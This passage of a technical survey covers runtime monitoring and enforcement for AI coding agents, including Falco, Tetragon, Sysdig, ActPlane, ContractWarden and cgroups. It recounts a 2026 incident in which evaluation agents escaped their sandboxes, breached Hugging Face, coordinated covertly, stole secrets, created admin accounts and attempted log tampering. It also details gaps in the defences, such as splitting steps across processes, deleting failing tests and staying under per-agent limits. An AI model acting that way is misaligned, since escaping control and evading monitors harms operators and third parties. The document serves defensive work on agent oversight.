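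That is higher than anything ACE's detectors achieved on withheld families, but the data are different. Most of the attacks change both what the agent sends to a tool and what it gets back, so by design they leave evidence in the text. When an attack changed only the input, another detector in the study caught 37% of cases. The attacked sessions all come from one model and the benign ones from eight, so, as Zavrak concedes, the detector may partly recognise that model's style. On a second collection with shorter sessions and subtler attacks, the best score was 0.784.

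Zavrak found that scores were inflated in the same way as in ACE's ordinary split. When the same tasks appeared in training and testing, the detector without text had an AUROC of 0.898 instead of 0.640, because it had learned which tools go with which task. A high AUROC from a random split is therefore weak evidence that a detector recognizes misuse, whichever layer the data come from.

*TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) detects misuse from the order of tool calls, which it learns from normal runs. A language model also summarises the conditions under which each sequence makes sense, for example that a patient with knee pain goes to orthopaedics. In a security exercise at a technology company, TraceAegis detected 132 of 140 attacks on the call sequence of an agent that looks for software vulnerabilities in five fixed stages. One of the detected attacks made the agent write its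 report before it had tested the code. Liu and colleagues give no false-alarm rate for this exercise.

Order works here because the agent has a set procedure. It may have been so uninformative in ACE because a general coding agent has none. Cui and colleagues point out that tool-call logs can also miss what happens inside a tool. Silent theft through logs is an example.

### From scores to alarms

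AUROC describes a ranking, but an operator has to choose a score above which the alarm goes off. King and colleagues report how many attacks the detectors catch if at most 1%, 5% or 10% of the other sessions may cause a false alarm:

| Detector | Evidence | Caught at 1% | Caught at 5% | Caught at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Kernel | 82.2% | 99.3% | 100% |
| XGBoost | Both | 86.2% | 93.6% | 97.0% |
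| TabPFN | Both | 85.6% | 92.3% | 97.8% |
| Qwen3-80B | Both | 0.7% | 0.7% | 73.3% |

Qwen's scores cluster at a few values, so one threshold flags almost nothing and the next one down flags 73% of the attacks along with 7.3% of the other sessions. Its AUROC of 0.835 in the ordinary split doesn't show this jump.

The other three rows look excellent, but they cover only altered MCP servers, come from the ordinary split, and use thresholds chosen on the test sessions. There are no such figures for withheld families, where the catch rates would almost certainly be lower.

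Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. Let *p* be the share of sessions that are malicious, *d* the share of those that the detector catches, and *f* the share of harmless sessions that set off an alarm. The share of alarms that are real is

*pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Suppose 1 session in 1,000 is malicious, and the detector catches 80% of malicious sessions but also raises an alarm on 5% of harmless ones (invented figures). In 100,000 sessions, it would catch 80 of the 100 malicious ones and raise false alarms on 4,995 of the 99,900 harmless ones, so only about 1.6% of its alarms would be real. In ACE, where 37% of the scored sessions are malicious, about 90% of the same detector's alarms would be real.

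At a 1% false-alarm rate, about 8% of XGBoost's alarms would be real. For half of the alarms to be real, a detector that catches 80% of misuse would need a false-alarm rate of 0.08%. ACE is too small to show whether any detector achieves that, because 0.08% of its roughly 2,300 benign sessions is about two.

At 1.6% precision, an operator who killed every session that set off an alarm would stop about 62 harmless sessions for each attack. Slowing the sessions instead would do less harm, but ACE's detectors score a session only after it ends, when most features have their final values and it is too late to slow it. Using these signals in a dynamic rate limit would require scoring sessions from partial counts while the agent is still working, which King and colleagues did not test.

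## From alarm to stop: Falco, Tetragon and Sysdig in operation

ACE's detectors score a session only after it ends. Falco and similar tools check each event while the agent is still working, so they have some chance of limiting the harm. How much harm they can prevent depends on whether the agent has to wait for the result of each check, and on what happens after an alert.

### How an event becomes a Falco alert

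Suppose an agent runs a Python script that reads a private SSH key and sends it to a server. An operator could write a Falco rule for the first step (an invented example):

```yaml
- rule: Agent opens a private key
  desc: A program started by my-agent opens an SSH key
  condition: >
    evt.type in (open, openat, openat2)
    and fd.name startswith /home/dev/.ssh/id_
    and proc.aname = my-agent
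  output: "%proc.name opened %fd.name"
  priority: WARNING
```

`proc.aname` stands for the names of a process's ancestors, so the rule covers every program in the agent's process tree. The event then takes this route:

1. Python calls `openat`, and the kernel opens the file. Falco's program at a kernel tracepoint copies the call, its arguments and its result into a buffer.
2. The kernel returns control to Python, which carries on.
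3. Falco's main program, which runs outside the kernel, takes the event from the buffer and looks up the process and its ancestors in a table it maintains.
4. Falco compares the event with its rules.
5. If a rule matches, Falco sends an alert, and a person or another program may act on it.

Python keeps running during steps 3 to 5. It needs only three more calls to read the key, connect and send, so the theft may be over before anyone can respond, even if the alert appears within a second.

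Running the rules outside the kernel slows the monitored programs less than running them inside it would. In a sample log from Falco, the kernel part takes about 0.2 microseconds when a call starts and another 0.2 when it ends. A program in the kernel also has only the raw arguments of a call, which it can't easily combine with other events.

### Lost events and too many alerts

The buffers have a fixed size, and Falco processes its main stream of events in a single thread. If events arrive faster than Falco can handle them, the buffers fill up and Falco loses events. Organisations that use Falco report that there is usually no problem below 1,000 events a second per processor, but that Falco may struggle to keep up above 3,000. The Falco project warns that these thresholds are rough, because short bursts matter as well as the average. The machine in the sample log has 96 processors and produces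 about 93,500 events a second, or 974 per processor, and Falco loses none of them.

Falco's guidance treats a loss of 1–2% of events as acceptable on a small number of busy servers. If Falco lost 1% of events at random, the rule above would miss about one in a hundred reads of the key. A rule that needed all four calls in the theft would miss about 4% of thefts (1 − 0.99⁴). Real losses come in bursts, so the risk during a large build is higher than these percentages suggest. Losing the event that started a process may do more damage than losing a file read, because Falco may then be unable to trace the process back to `my-agent`, and the rule would not fire for anything the process does.

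To drop fewer events, an operator can use larger buffers, monitor fewer kinds of call or simplify the rules. Cloud Security Alliance's *Kernel Introspection from Linux to Windows* recommends discarding irrelevant events in the kernel, because most of the overhead comes from sending events out of it. Falco counts the events it drops. An older version could respond to a drop by ignoring it, logging it, raising an alert or shutting itself down. Shutting down makes sense only if something also stops the agents, which would otherwise continue unmonitored.

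Too many alerts can be as bad as too few events. Two of Falco's default rules fired in nearly every ACE session, so a team running 500 sessions a day would get about 1,000 alerts a day from them even if nothing was wrong. *Kernel-level policy enforcement*, a guide from the software company VirtusLab, warns that people ignore a monitor that raises hundreds of alerts per task.

### Killing the process or refusing the call

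Tetragon, an open-source security tool that also uses eBPF, can respond from within the kernel without first sending an event to a person. Tetragon's *Enforcement* describes two responses. An override prevents a call from running and returns an error to the program, but it generally works only for system calls and the kernel's security checks. The other response is SIGKILL, a signal that ends the process and cannot be ignored.

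SIGKILL is less reliable at preventing harm, because the kernel acts on the signal only when it is about to return control to the program. By then the call may already have taken effect. Haesbaert, in *Signaling from within*, tested this for the security company Elastic on four Linux file systems. The signal killed the program every time, but calls to delete, rename or shorten a file, or change its permissions, still succeeded. Writes failed on three of the file systems, which check for a pending kill signal before writing, but succeeded on the fourth, Btrfs.

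Suppose a rule forbids agents to delete anything from a photo archive, and an agent's `rm -r` command deletes 1,000 of its 5,000 files per second. The responses would compare as follows (invented figures):

| Response | When it takes effect | Files lost |
|---|---|---|
| Alert to a person, who reacts after ten minutes | Long after the command has finished | 5,000 |
| Alert to a script that kills the process | After half a second | 500 |
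| SIGKILL from within the kernel | After the first deletion | 1 |
| Refusal from within the kernel | Before the first deletion | 0 |

Killing the process works better against key theft. The kernel may complete the read, but the process ends before it can send the key anywhere. If the rule triggers only on the send, the key may already have been sent. Haesbaert didn't test network connections, but data that a killed program wrote to a pipe to another program did get through. Tetragon's documentation recommends combining the kill signal with an override if the operation must not happen.

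A kill also ends only the process that broke the rule, which in the photo example is `rm`. The harness keeps running and reports the failure to the model, which may try again with a Python script and delete another file. Killing the harness would prevent the retry but also discard the rest of the agent's work. ActPlane, covered in the next section, sends the agent an explanation with the refusal.

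Both responses need rules that are almost never wrong. Vaughan, in *eBPF Runtime Observability for Codex CLI*, recommends using Tetragon mainly to observe coding agents, and killing processes only for operations that should never happen, such as loading a kernel module. He argues that the files an agent uses and the servers it contacts change with every prompt, so a strict list of allowed servers could break the next `npm install`. This is one practitioner's advice, without measurements, but it agrees with what ACE found about Falco's default rules.

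### Asking before the action

Some products check an agent's actions earlier, at the tool call. Prempti, an experimental tool described in Falco's *Guardrails and Observability for AI Coding Agents*, applies Falco rules to a coding agent's tool calls before they run and returns allow, deny or ask. But it checks only what the agent declares. CNCF's *Introducing Prempti* (2026) acknowledges that if an agent compiles a program and runs it, Prempti receives the two commands but no information about what the program does.

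Sysdig AI Defense combines both layers. In March 2026, Sysdig, which created Falco, announced detections for risky actions by coding agents, and it has since added ways to stop them. According to Help Net Security's *Sysdig AI Defense puts runtime guardrails on AI agents*, the product allows an action, holds it until a user approves it, or blocks it. If a forbidden action gets past these checks, the product kills the process. It collects tool calls and their arguments from the harness and a record of what ran from the kernel. It also considers what a credential gives access to, so it treats reading a test system's key as noise and reading a production key as an incident. Policies start in alert mode, and a team switches to enforcement when it is ready.

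A hold resembles pH's delays, except that it lasts until somebody approves or rejects the action. It suits actions that are suspicious but often legitimate, such as publishing a package. However, an agent working overnight may wait until morning, and frequent requests would bring back the approval fatigue that sandboxes were meant to reduce. It is also unclear from the announcement whether the product holds actions in the harness or in the kernel. A hold in the harness would not catch a tampered tool that reads a key while carrying out an approved call.

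Sysdig reports that the kernel records about seven processes for every action in an agent's log. This is plausible, since a single `make test` starts several programs, but Sysdig doesn't give its method, its sample size, a breakdown by agent or the number of processes that were harmful. There appears to be no published independent test of how many attacks the product stops or how often it blocks legitimate work. ACE supports the idea of combining evidence from both layers, but it didn't test this product or any response to an alarm.

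### Four warnings before the runs stopped

The best public evidence about responses comes from a failure in July 2026, when OpenAI was using an evaluation called ExploitGym to test whether its models could exploit software flaws. The agents escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for solutions to their tasks. OpenAI had switched off some of its product safeguards to measure what the models could do.

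OpenAI's technical report lists several warnings:

| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team notices agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handle the July outage are unaware of the message exchange |
| 27 June | An alert reports a port sweep, a search for open network services | Staff trace it to ExploitGym and advise that the run need not stop |
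| 5 July | An alert follows the failure of an internal service that the agents had overloaded | Staff take the service offline and rebuild it, and evaluations resume on 7 July |
| 19 July | An alert reports unusual requests involving account permissions | Staff begin to stop the runs |

The agents were inside Hugging Face's systems from 11 to 13 July, after the third warning and before the fourth. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) and IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) both emphasise the missed warnings. The June alert supports that emphasis most clearly, because the monitor worked and staff identified the right evaluation but let it continue.

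Responders were also slow to act on the last alert, which came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July. They began stopping the runs at 17:37, 5 hours and 34 minutes later. In between, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's monitoring tool, and gained full control of a host machine. In a summary of a separate investigation, Greenblatt also mentions attempts to tamper with logs, though OpenAI found that none of the attempts it observed had changed the logs its graders and monitors receive.

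Stopping everything took much longer. OpenAI had blocked new ExploitGym runs by 20 July and reported that all work with that family of models had been shut down by 23 July. But on 29 July, staff found another version still running and stopped it. OpenAI is now building tools that can halt evaluations by task, agent type or kind of workload.

OpenAI's other remedy is to monitor the models' chain of thought, the text a model writes while reasoning. These monitors did not run on the evaluations in July. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) estimates that the current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. The estimate is probably optimistic, because OpenAI improved the monitors using lessons from this incident. Even an earlier alert wouldn't have helped if staff had again decided to let the run continue.

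OpenAI has therefore changed the default. After the most severe alerts, responders must pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. That is far better than five and a half hours, but still slow compared with an agent. On 11 July, the agents shared live credentials with other agents 26 minutes after they first extracted internal data from a Hugging Face server.

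OpenAI's reports include the types and times of alerts, requests to internal services, and excerpts from the agents' messages and reasoning. They omit system-call records, process trees, the thresholds behind the alerts, and the number of other alerts that staff had to handle, so readers cannot tell whether a tool like Falco would have raised the alarm sooner. OpenAI is adding sensors on its host machines to detect suspicious behaviour, which suggests that it considered the earlier coverage inadequate.

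### A threshold for each agent, and 1,200 agents

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating the agents' behaviour. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board from 7 to 13 July, and that about 700 took part in the attack. Greenblatt (2026) explains in a summary with the same title that the agents ran in separate sandboxes.

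That is an average of 58 messages and files per agent, or about eight a day, although some agents must have posted far more. A monitor that counts each agent's actions separately could easily miss traffic of this size. If each agent may make 60 requests a minute, 1,200 agents can together make 72,000 requests a minute without any agent exceeding its limit. That is about the number of messages and files posted in the whole week.

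The contents of one sandbox might not have revealed much either. OpenAI had given agents access to the internal service so they could install software packages. A system-call monitor would have recorded a connection to an allowed server and an exchange of data, as it would during a package installation. The pattern is easier to find at the shared service, where an operator can count how many agents that should be working independently are writing to the same place. But before July, many agents shared a login there, which must have made them harder to tell apart.

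The outage in early July fits this explanation, because the agents' combined activity overloaded the service, which led to an alert. This is a good reason to add limits for groups of agents. However, OpenAI hasn't published activity rates for individual agents, so the outage doesn't show whether each one stayed below a sensible limit.

The stop also has to cover the group of agents. Agents in later runs used credentials and tools that earlier agents had left behind, so killing the process that set off an alarm would not have ended the attack. During the response, OpenAI's staff also had to disable 311 storage areas the agents had used for messages and remove 22 administrator accounts the agents had created. OpenAI now plans to treat unauthorised coordination between agents or runs as a reason in itself to escalate.

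### The training run of 20 September

A second incident occurred on 20 September, less than a month after OpenAI published its plans, when an agent in a training run got around the limits on its internet access. VirtusLab, citing a Fortune article, writes that monitoring partly caught it and that the automatic shutdown failed, but doesn't explain how or why the shutdown failed. No known OpenAI publication confirms the failure. OpenAI said it had stopped the affected run and was pausing other work in which its most capable models use tools, according to *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026).

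In June, staff could have stopped the run but chose not to. If VirtusLab is right, the September incident happened because the mechanism that was supposed to act without staff didn't work. An operator can check for both problems by triggering a harmless alarm during a real run and timing how long it takes for all the agent's processes to end, including any jobs it has scheduled for later. OpenAI's August plan includes regular automated checks that its controls work, but it doesn't specify whether these will also test the shutdown.

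## Rules that depend on earlier actions: ActPlane and ContractWarden

Falco and Tetragon apply their rules to one event at a time. Either tool can react when an agent opens a private key or when it connects to a server. But Galletta (2026) points out in *Enforcement of In-Kernel Stateful Security Policies via eBPF* that neither can base its decision about the connection on the earlier read. Many instructions that people write for coding agents require checking earlier actions, such as the instruction to run the tests before each commit.

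### What projects ask of their agents

*ActPlane*, an open-source rule engine released in June 2026, enforces such instructions in the kernel. Its developers, several of whom also built AgentSight, first studied the instruction files, such as `CLAUDE.md` and `AGENTS.md`, that 64 software projects had written for coding agents. They found 1,361 policies, of which 83% concern actions the operating system can observe and 16% need a memory of earlier events. Many of the observable policies are about what a file contains, such as its coding style, which an ordinary code checker can judge better. That leaves 607 policies, or 45% of the total, for ActPlane to enforce. The percentages are approximate, because language models cross-checked the sorting and people reviewed only 100 policies.

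Only 26.4% of the observable policies can become rules without knowledge of the project or the task. The test command may be `make test` in one project and `go test` in another, and if an instruction says to leave unrelated files alone, which files are unrelated depends on the task.

Few of these policies are about theft. When ActPlane's developers turned the 607 policies into rules, 60% of the operations covered were program starts, 37% were file writes, and less than 1% were network operations. Project owners mostly want a well-meaning agent to work carefully, so the study is weak evidence about which rules would stop an attacker.

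### Labels that spread with the data

ActPlane tracks earlier events by attaching labels to processes, files and network addresses. A rule author names a source, such as the file `.env`, where many projects keep passwords. Anything that matches the source gets its label. Like Agent-Warden's marker, the label spreads through reads, writes and new processes, but it also spreads through network connections. ActPlane stores an object's labels as a row of 64 bits and combines two rows with a bitwise OR. If a process with the label `AGENT` (01) reads a file with the label `SECRET` (10), the process ends up with both labels (11).

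ActPlane uses its labels to respond to operations as they happen, whereas AgentLoupe uses similar labels to trace an attack afterwards. When a labelled process attempts an operation that a rule covers, `block` refuses the operation, `kill` ends the process after the operation, and `notify` lets the process continue but sends the agent a message. According to the *ActPlane* project page, `block` works only if the kernel allows eBPF programs on LSM hooks. Otherwise, only `notify` and `kill` are available.

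### Keeping `.env` off the network

A rule to keep passwords on the machine might look like this (an invented example in ActPlane's format):

```
source SECRET = file "**/.env"

rule keep-secrets-local:
  block connect endpoint "*" if SECRET
  because "This process has read data from .env. Do not use the network."
```

Suppose a planted prompt makes the agent steal the file in two stages:

| Operation | Result |
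|---|---|
| A Python script reads `.env` | The script gets the label |
| It writes a compressed copy to `/tmp/cache.bin` | The copy gets the label |
| The script ends, and an hour later another one reads the copy | The new script gets the label |
| The new script connects to `attacker.example` | The kernel refuses |

The copy has a different name and different bytes, but it keeps the label. A static rule against reading `.env` would also have stopped the theft, but it would have blocked the web shop's tests, which need the database password in that file.

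The history rule also stops the tests. The test process reads `.env` and then connects to the database on the same machine, so the rule needs an exception for local addresses. A label records only that secret data may have reached a process, not whether the process is sending that data.

The rule is harder to apply to the harness. If the agent opens `.env` with a file tool that runs inside the harness, the harness gets the label and can't open new connections to the model's provider. An exception for the provider's address would fix that, but every command the harness starts afterward would still inherit the label, so `npm install` would fail for the rest of the session. This would inconvenience a developer who only wanted to install a package, but it fits the rule's purpose, because the password is now in the model's prompt and the model could put it into any later command.

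Labels do not expire by default, so restrictions pile up over a long session, a problem known as over-tainting. Starting a new label for each prompt, as Bao and colleagues do, would not help here, because the agent could then upload `.env` after the next prompt. ActPlane lets whoever wrote a rule clear its labels. Its developers also suggest starting a fresh process without the inherited labels. Only a trusted program should be able to start such a process, because an agent that could remove its own labels could also send out the password.

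Labels don't solve the web shop's npm problem either, because a release and a theft both upload the source code to the same registry. A rule against uploading labeled source code would block both. An operator could instead label whatever comes from unfamiliar websites and refuse `npm publish` to processes with that label. A planted web page could then no longer trigger the upload, but the agent also couldn't publish a release the developer asked for in a session where it had read a page from an unfamiliar website.

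### Tests before every commit

The instruction about tests needs an order of events as well as a label. This rule follows an example on ActPlane's project page:

```
source AGENT = exec "claude"

rule test-before-commit:
  block exec "git" "commit"
    if AGENT unless after exec "make" "test" exits 0
    since write "src/**"
  because "Files changed since the last passing test. Run make test, then commit."
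```

If *T* is the time at which the last successful test run ended and *E* is the time of the last write to `src`, the kernel allows the commit only if *T* > *E*. In a short session, this works out as follows:

| Action | May the agent commit now? |
|---|---|
| Edits `src/cart.py` | No |
| Runs `make test`, which fails | No |
| Edits `src/cart.py` again | No |
| Runs `make test`, which passes | Yes |
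| Corrects a comment in `src/cart.py` | No |

Without the `since` line, one successful run would permit commits for the rest of the session. Without `exits 0`, a failed run would also count.

The rule could still allow a commit of code that hasn't passed its tests. An agent could delete a failing test, which is outside `src`, or change the Makefile so that `make test` does nothing. ActPlane recognises programs by name, so a commit through a Python Git library might never start a program called `git`. And because the rule only checks for edits made after the test run ends, an edit by a second agent during the run would count as tested.

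### Which rules the kernel can keep

An operator may also write a rule that the kernel can't enforce. BPFence, Galletta's rule system for Linux programs in general, checks for this before anything runs. Its compiler rejects any rule for blocking an event that doesn't pass through an LSM hook.

Galletta also proves that the monitor built from a rule detects every violation of that rule and raises no false alarms, provided the monitor receives all the relevant events. The proof covers only the rule as written, which may still describe the attack poorly.

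In one of Galletta's examples, BPFence kills a process that reads an SSH key, connects to port 22 and then starts another program. BPFence keeps this history either for each process or for each container. With per-process histories, an attacker can divide the steps between programs. Galletta's proofs assume that attackers don't try this, though BPFence does pass a process's history to its children. With one history for the whole container, an ordinary `git push` over SSH would complete the first two steps, and the kernel would kill the next command the agent ran. ActPlane's labels avoid part of this dilemma because they follow files between otherwise unrelated processes.

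In seven case studies, BPFence stopped or reported the attack program and left a similar harmless program alone. The case studies show the rules work as intended, but there are far too few of them to estimate a false-alarm rate. A web server handled 5.5% fewer requests with two of the policies loaded.

### Agents may add rules but not remove them

Since most project policies depend on context, ActPlane lets agents write the rules. A Codex agent with GPT-5.5 translated all 607 policies into rules that compiled, for about three cents per policy. Compiling shows only that a rule's syntax is valid. People again checked a sample of 100.

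An agent that could also delete rules could free itself, either on an attacker's instructions or because a rule stood between it and a finished task. ActPlane therefore groups rules into nested domains, each of which covers a process tree:

policy(*D*) = policy(parent of *D*) + rules added in *D*

A sub-agent's domain inherits everything in its parent's domain, and the sub-agent can only add to it. Landlock's layers work in a similar way. A checker in the kernel examines each change and also rejects changes that would get around an inherited rule indirectly. For example, if an operator forbids commits unless the tests have run, the agent can't add a label that makes another program count as the tests.

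### The 190-trace test

To test ActPlane, its developers took 38 rules from 15 projects and had a Codex agent write five short work sessions, or traces, for each rule. Two traces obey the rule and three break it: one directly through a tool call, one through a script that the agent writes and then runs, and one through a file that looks harmless but contains the forbidden step. The developers replayed each trace and let the tested agent take up to five more steps.

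An outcome counts as correct if the system did not intervene in a trace that followed the rules, or if it intervened in a violation and the agent then tried to comply.

| System | Violations corrected (of 114) | Obedient traces left alone (of 76) | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model that checks each tool call | 44 | 48 | 48.4% |
| Text patterns applied to tool calls | 38 | 48 | 45.3% |
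| FIDES (labels on data in tool calls) | 41 | 52 | 48.9% |
| ActPlane without explanations | 27 | 75 | 53.7% |
| ActPlane | 86 | 58 | 75.8% |

A system that never intervened would score 40%, because 76 of the 190 traces break no rule. The three tool-layer systems scored only slightly higher. They caught almost none of the indirect violations, in which a harmless-looking file hides the forbidden operation and a subprocess carries it out. They did about as well as ActPlane on direct violations, so ActPlane's lead would shrink in a test with fewer indirect ones.

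The explanations made little difference to how many violations ActPlane detected (77% with them and 75% without), but they made the agent much more likely to try to comply after a detection (98% of cases, compared with 31% without). The agent can learn what to do next from the text after `because`. Without that text, an agent whose commit is refused has no reason to think that running the tests would help.

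Explanations also raised the number of obedient traces that ActPlane disturbed from 1 to 18. The developers attribute 17 of the 18 to overly broad rules. The version without explanations presumably made many of the same mistakes, but they went unnoticed because about two thirds of the clauses written for the 607 policies only notify, and a `notify` rule without a message has no effect on the agent. With a message, an overly broad rule warns an agent that is doing legitimate work, which the test counts as an error. Part of the improvement in successes probably also comes from `notify` rules starting to work at all, and not from better explanations of refusals.

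The developers let the rule-writing agent revise its rules once after seeing the 28 violations that ActPlane had failed to correct. On a second run, ActPlane corrected 26 of them. But the agent had already seen these violations, and the rerun included no other cases, so it doesn't show whether the revised rules disrupt legitimate work more often.

The same language model, Qwen3.6-27B, ran the tested agent and judged all the outcomes. People reviewed 50 random judgements, along with those the judge had marked as doubtful, and agreed with all of them. With a random sample of only 50, the error rate could still be as high as about 6%. ActPlane scored 77.4% with DeepSeek V4 Pro in both roles, so the result doesn't depend on one model. The standard was generous, however, because an agent only had to start working towards compliance and didn't need to finish the task.

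### Overhead and complete tasks

With 32 rules loaded, replaying an agent's tool calls took 1.9% longer and compiling the Linux kernel took 6.5% longer. The highest overhead, with 100 rules, was 8.4%. Each figure comes from three runs in which no rule fired. These figures are easier to trust than AgentSight's because the replay involved no live model. Single operations slow down much more. Opening a file took 0.58 microseconds without ActPlane and 13.4 microseconds with 100 rules, but each such delay is small compared with the seconds an agent spends waiting for each reply from its model.

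On 21 complete coding tasks, ActPlane raised the score for doing what the user asked by 9.9 points and the score for following instructions by only 2.8. A second agent adjusted the rules while the first one worked, so some of the improvement may be due to the second agent's guidance.

A larger test measured safety using *OpenAgentSafety* (Vijayvargiya, Soni and colleagues, 2025), a collection of tasks that gives agents real tools to see how often they behave unsafely. In the original study, the rate of unsafe behavior on tasks that gave an opportunity for harm ranged from 49% for Claude Sonnet 4 to 73% for o3-mini. ActPlane's developers ran 361 of the tasks with and without their system. Without it, the agent did something unsafe in 106 tasks, such as leaking credentials or altering financial records. ActPlane stopped the unsafe operation in 78 of these (74%), but it also intervened in 16%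 of the tasks that had been safe without it.

In this test, GPT-5.5 wrote the rules for each task from the task's description, before the agent started. Because the descriptions ask for the harmful action, GPT-5.5 could tell from them what to forbid. The test therefore covers users who request harm. In a prompt injection, the description would be benign, and the harmful instruction would arrive later, in a file or web page that the rule writer never reads. Rules for that case have to protect particular files or destinations regardless of the task.

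Most of the 28 failures involved actions that file and process rules can't cover, such as sending a harmful chat message or changing a database inside another service's container. Vijayvargiya and colleagues combine fixed checks with a judging model, so this result also depends partly on a model's judgment.

### ContractWarden: a few protected files

Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *ContractWarden*, take a narrower approach. Their system, from the team behind Agent-Warden, has no language for writing rules. A person lists the files and directories to protect and chooses one of three settings for each. For the web shop, the list might be:

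| File or directory | Setting | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| `src` | `allow` | No added restriction |
| `~/.ssh` | `deny` | The kernel refuses to open, create, rename or delete anything there |
| `.env` | `no_egress` | A process may read the file but then loses access to the network |

A model may propose the settings, but a person has to confirm every one. ContractWarden then creates the process for the task and holds it until the settings are in the kernel, because otherwise untrusted code could run for a moment before the rules applied to it. If any step fails, the task doesn't start.

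The `no_egress` setting serves the same purpose as the `.env` rule above. Its label spreads through files and new processes, and also through pipes and local sockets, which programs on the same machine use to exchange data. The kernel checks the label when a process creates a socket, when it connects and each time it sends. The check on sending, which ActPlane lacks, matters because a program can connect before it reads `.env` and then send the password over the open connection.

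In Agent-Warden, Cui and colleagues passed the marker from a process to its parent when the process ended. ContractWarden does not do this. A false link in a trace wastes some of an investigator's time, but in ContractWarden it would cut the parent off from the network.

Cui and colleagues tested ContractWarden 30 times on each of 19 properties, and it passed all 570 runs. The tests included renamed files, reused process numbers and data passed through another program. Cui and colleagues ran ActPlane once on each property, and it fully passed nine. Besides the missing check on sending, ActPlane sometimes left an empty file behind when it blocked a file's creation. The 19 properties come from ContractWarden's design goals and include none of ActPlane's rules about the order of events, so the comparison is useful mainly as a list of gaps to close.

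The two systems' costs in the same file tests were:

| Machine | ContractWarden | ActPlane |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual machine | 12–13% | 33–61% |
| Physical machine | 36–62% | 137–179% |

These percentages are higher than ActPlane's 1.9% to 8.4%, but the test programs did nothing except open, read and close files. In another measurement by Cui and colleagues, ContractWarden added about a quarter of a microsecond to each cycle of opening, reading and closing a file. At that rate, a build that opened 100,000 files would take about 0.03 seconds longer.

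ContractWarden protects only the files on its list. The person may choose the wrong setting or, after many such requests, confirm whatever the model proposes. Cui and colleagues did not test how well people make these choices. The system also doesn't explain its refusals to the agent. Judging by the ActPlane test, many agents will then try other ways to do the same thing.

The `no_egress` setting also has no list of permitted destinations, so it blocks network access entirely. If a command reads `.env` and prints something, the output normally reaches the harness through a pipe. Under ContractWarden's rules, the harness would then get the label and lose its connection to a model that runs on a provider's servers. A shared service such as Docker, which receives commands through a local socket, could lose its network access in the same way, and no ordinary program can remove the label. How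 often this would happen in practice is unknown, because Cui and colleagues measured file operations rather than working agents.

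## Throttling memory and processor use: AgentCgroup

ActPlane and ContractWarden control which operations an agent may perform, but they don't limit how much memory or processor time it uses. A test suite that breaks no rule can still fill a machine's memory and crash other agents on it. Linux limits resource use with control groups. AgentCgroup, a research prototype, creates a separate one for each shell command an agent runs.

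### Slowing, freezing and killing

Control groups form a tree. Each group appears as a directory of files, and a program sets a limit by writing a number to one of the files. A limit on a group also covers every group below it. According to *cgroup v2* in the Linux kernel documentation, an operator can let an ordinary user create subgroups within a group, but nothing in them can escape the limits set above. An agent without root privileges could therefore tighten its own limits but not loosen the operator's.

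| Setting | Effect | Can the work continue? |
|---|---|---|
| `memory.high`, a soft limit | The kernel slows the group's processes and tries to take memory back | Yes, slowly |
| `memory.max`, a hard limit | The kernel ends a process if it can't take enough memory back | Not in that process |
| `cpu.max` | The group gets a set amount of processor time per period | Yes, slowly |
| `cgroup.freeze` | Every process in the group stops | Yes, once somebody unfreezes it |
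| `cgroup.kill` | Every process in the group ends | No |

The kernel can take memory back by, for example, discarding copies of files that it can reread from disk. The kernel never kills a process for exceeding the soft limit, but under extreme conditions a group can grow past that limit. The documentation therefore recommends the soft limit when another program watches the group and can relieve the memory pressure. At the hard limit, the kernel's out-of-memory killer chooses a process to end, unless an operator has set it to end all of the group's processes together.

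Freezing a group stops its processes from requesting more memory but doesn't release the memory they already hold. `cgroup.kill` ends every process in the group, including child processes that are starting at that moment, while Tetragon's kill signal ends only the process that broke a rule.

Writing `20000 100000` to `cpu.max`, for instance, sets a fixed limit of 20 milliseconds of processor time in every 100.

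### What coding agents normally use

To choose a limit, an operator needs to know how much memory and processor time an agent normally uses. Zheng, Yang and colleagues measured this for *AgentCgroup* in February 2026, using Claude Code on tasks from SWE-rebench, a collection of real software problems. They did 111 tasks with GLM-4.7-Flash, which ran on their own machine, and repeated 33 of them with Claude Haiku 4.5. Each of the 144 runs had its own container with no resource limits, and they recorded its memory and processor use once a second.

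Claude Code itself needed about 185 MB of memory. Most of the variation came from the commands it ran, which typically raised memory use to between 500 MB and 2 GB for a second or two. In the most extreme run, on the medical imaging library pydicom, memory use peaked at 4,060 MB, 15.4 times the mean of 264 MB. The least demanding task peaked at 197 MB. Processor use averaged only 13.2% of one core with Haiku and 7.6% with GLM, so a machine that hosts many agents runs out of memory long before processor time.

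Memory use depends more on the type of command than on the tool that runs it. Git commands added 13.5 MB on average and commands for looking through files added 4.5 MB. For test suites, the 95th percentile was 518 MB with Haiku and 234 MB with GLM. The length of the agent's conversation barely predicted peak memory (correlation below 0.11).

Earlier runs may not be a reliable guide either. When Zheng and colleagues ran one task three times, it took 402, 222 and 259 seconds, and the agent wrote a different solution each time. This is only one task, and they don't report each run's memory use, so it is better evidence that agents vary their approach than that their memory needs vary.

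### Why a constant limit fits badly

Suppose a machine has 128 GB of memory, every agent behaves like the one in the pydicom run, and the operator reserves each agent's full limit:

| Limit for each agent | Agents that fit | Average share of reserved memory in use | Does the run survive its peak? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,060 MB | 32 | 6.5% | Yes |
| 2,000 MB | 65 | 13% | No |
| 264 MB | 496 | All of it, on paper | No |

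The highest memory limit leaves more than 90% of the memory idle on average. The lowest causes the tests to be killed, and a limit in between still leaves most of the memory unused and doesn't prevent the run from failing.

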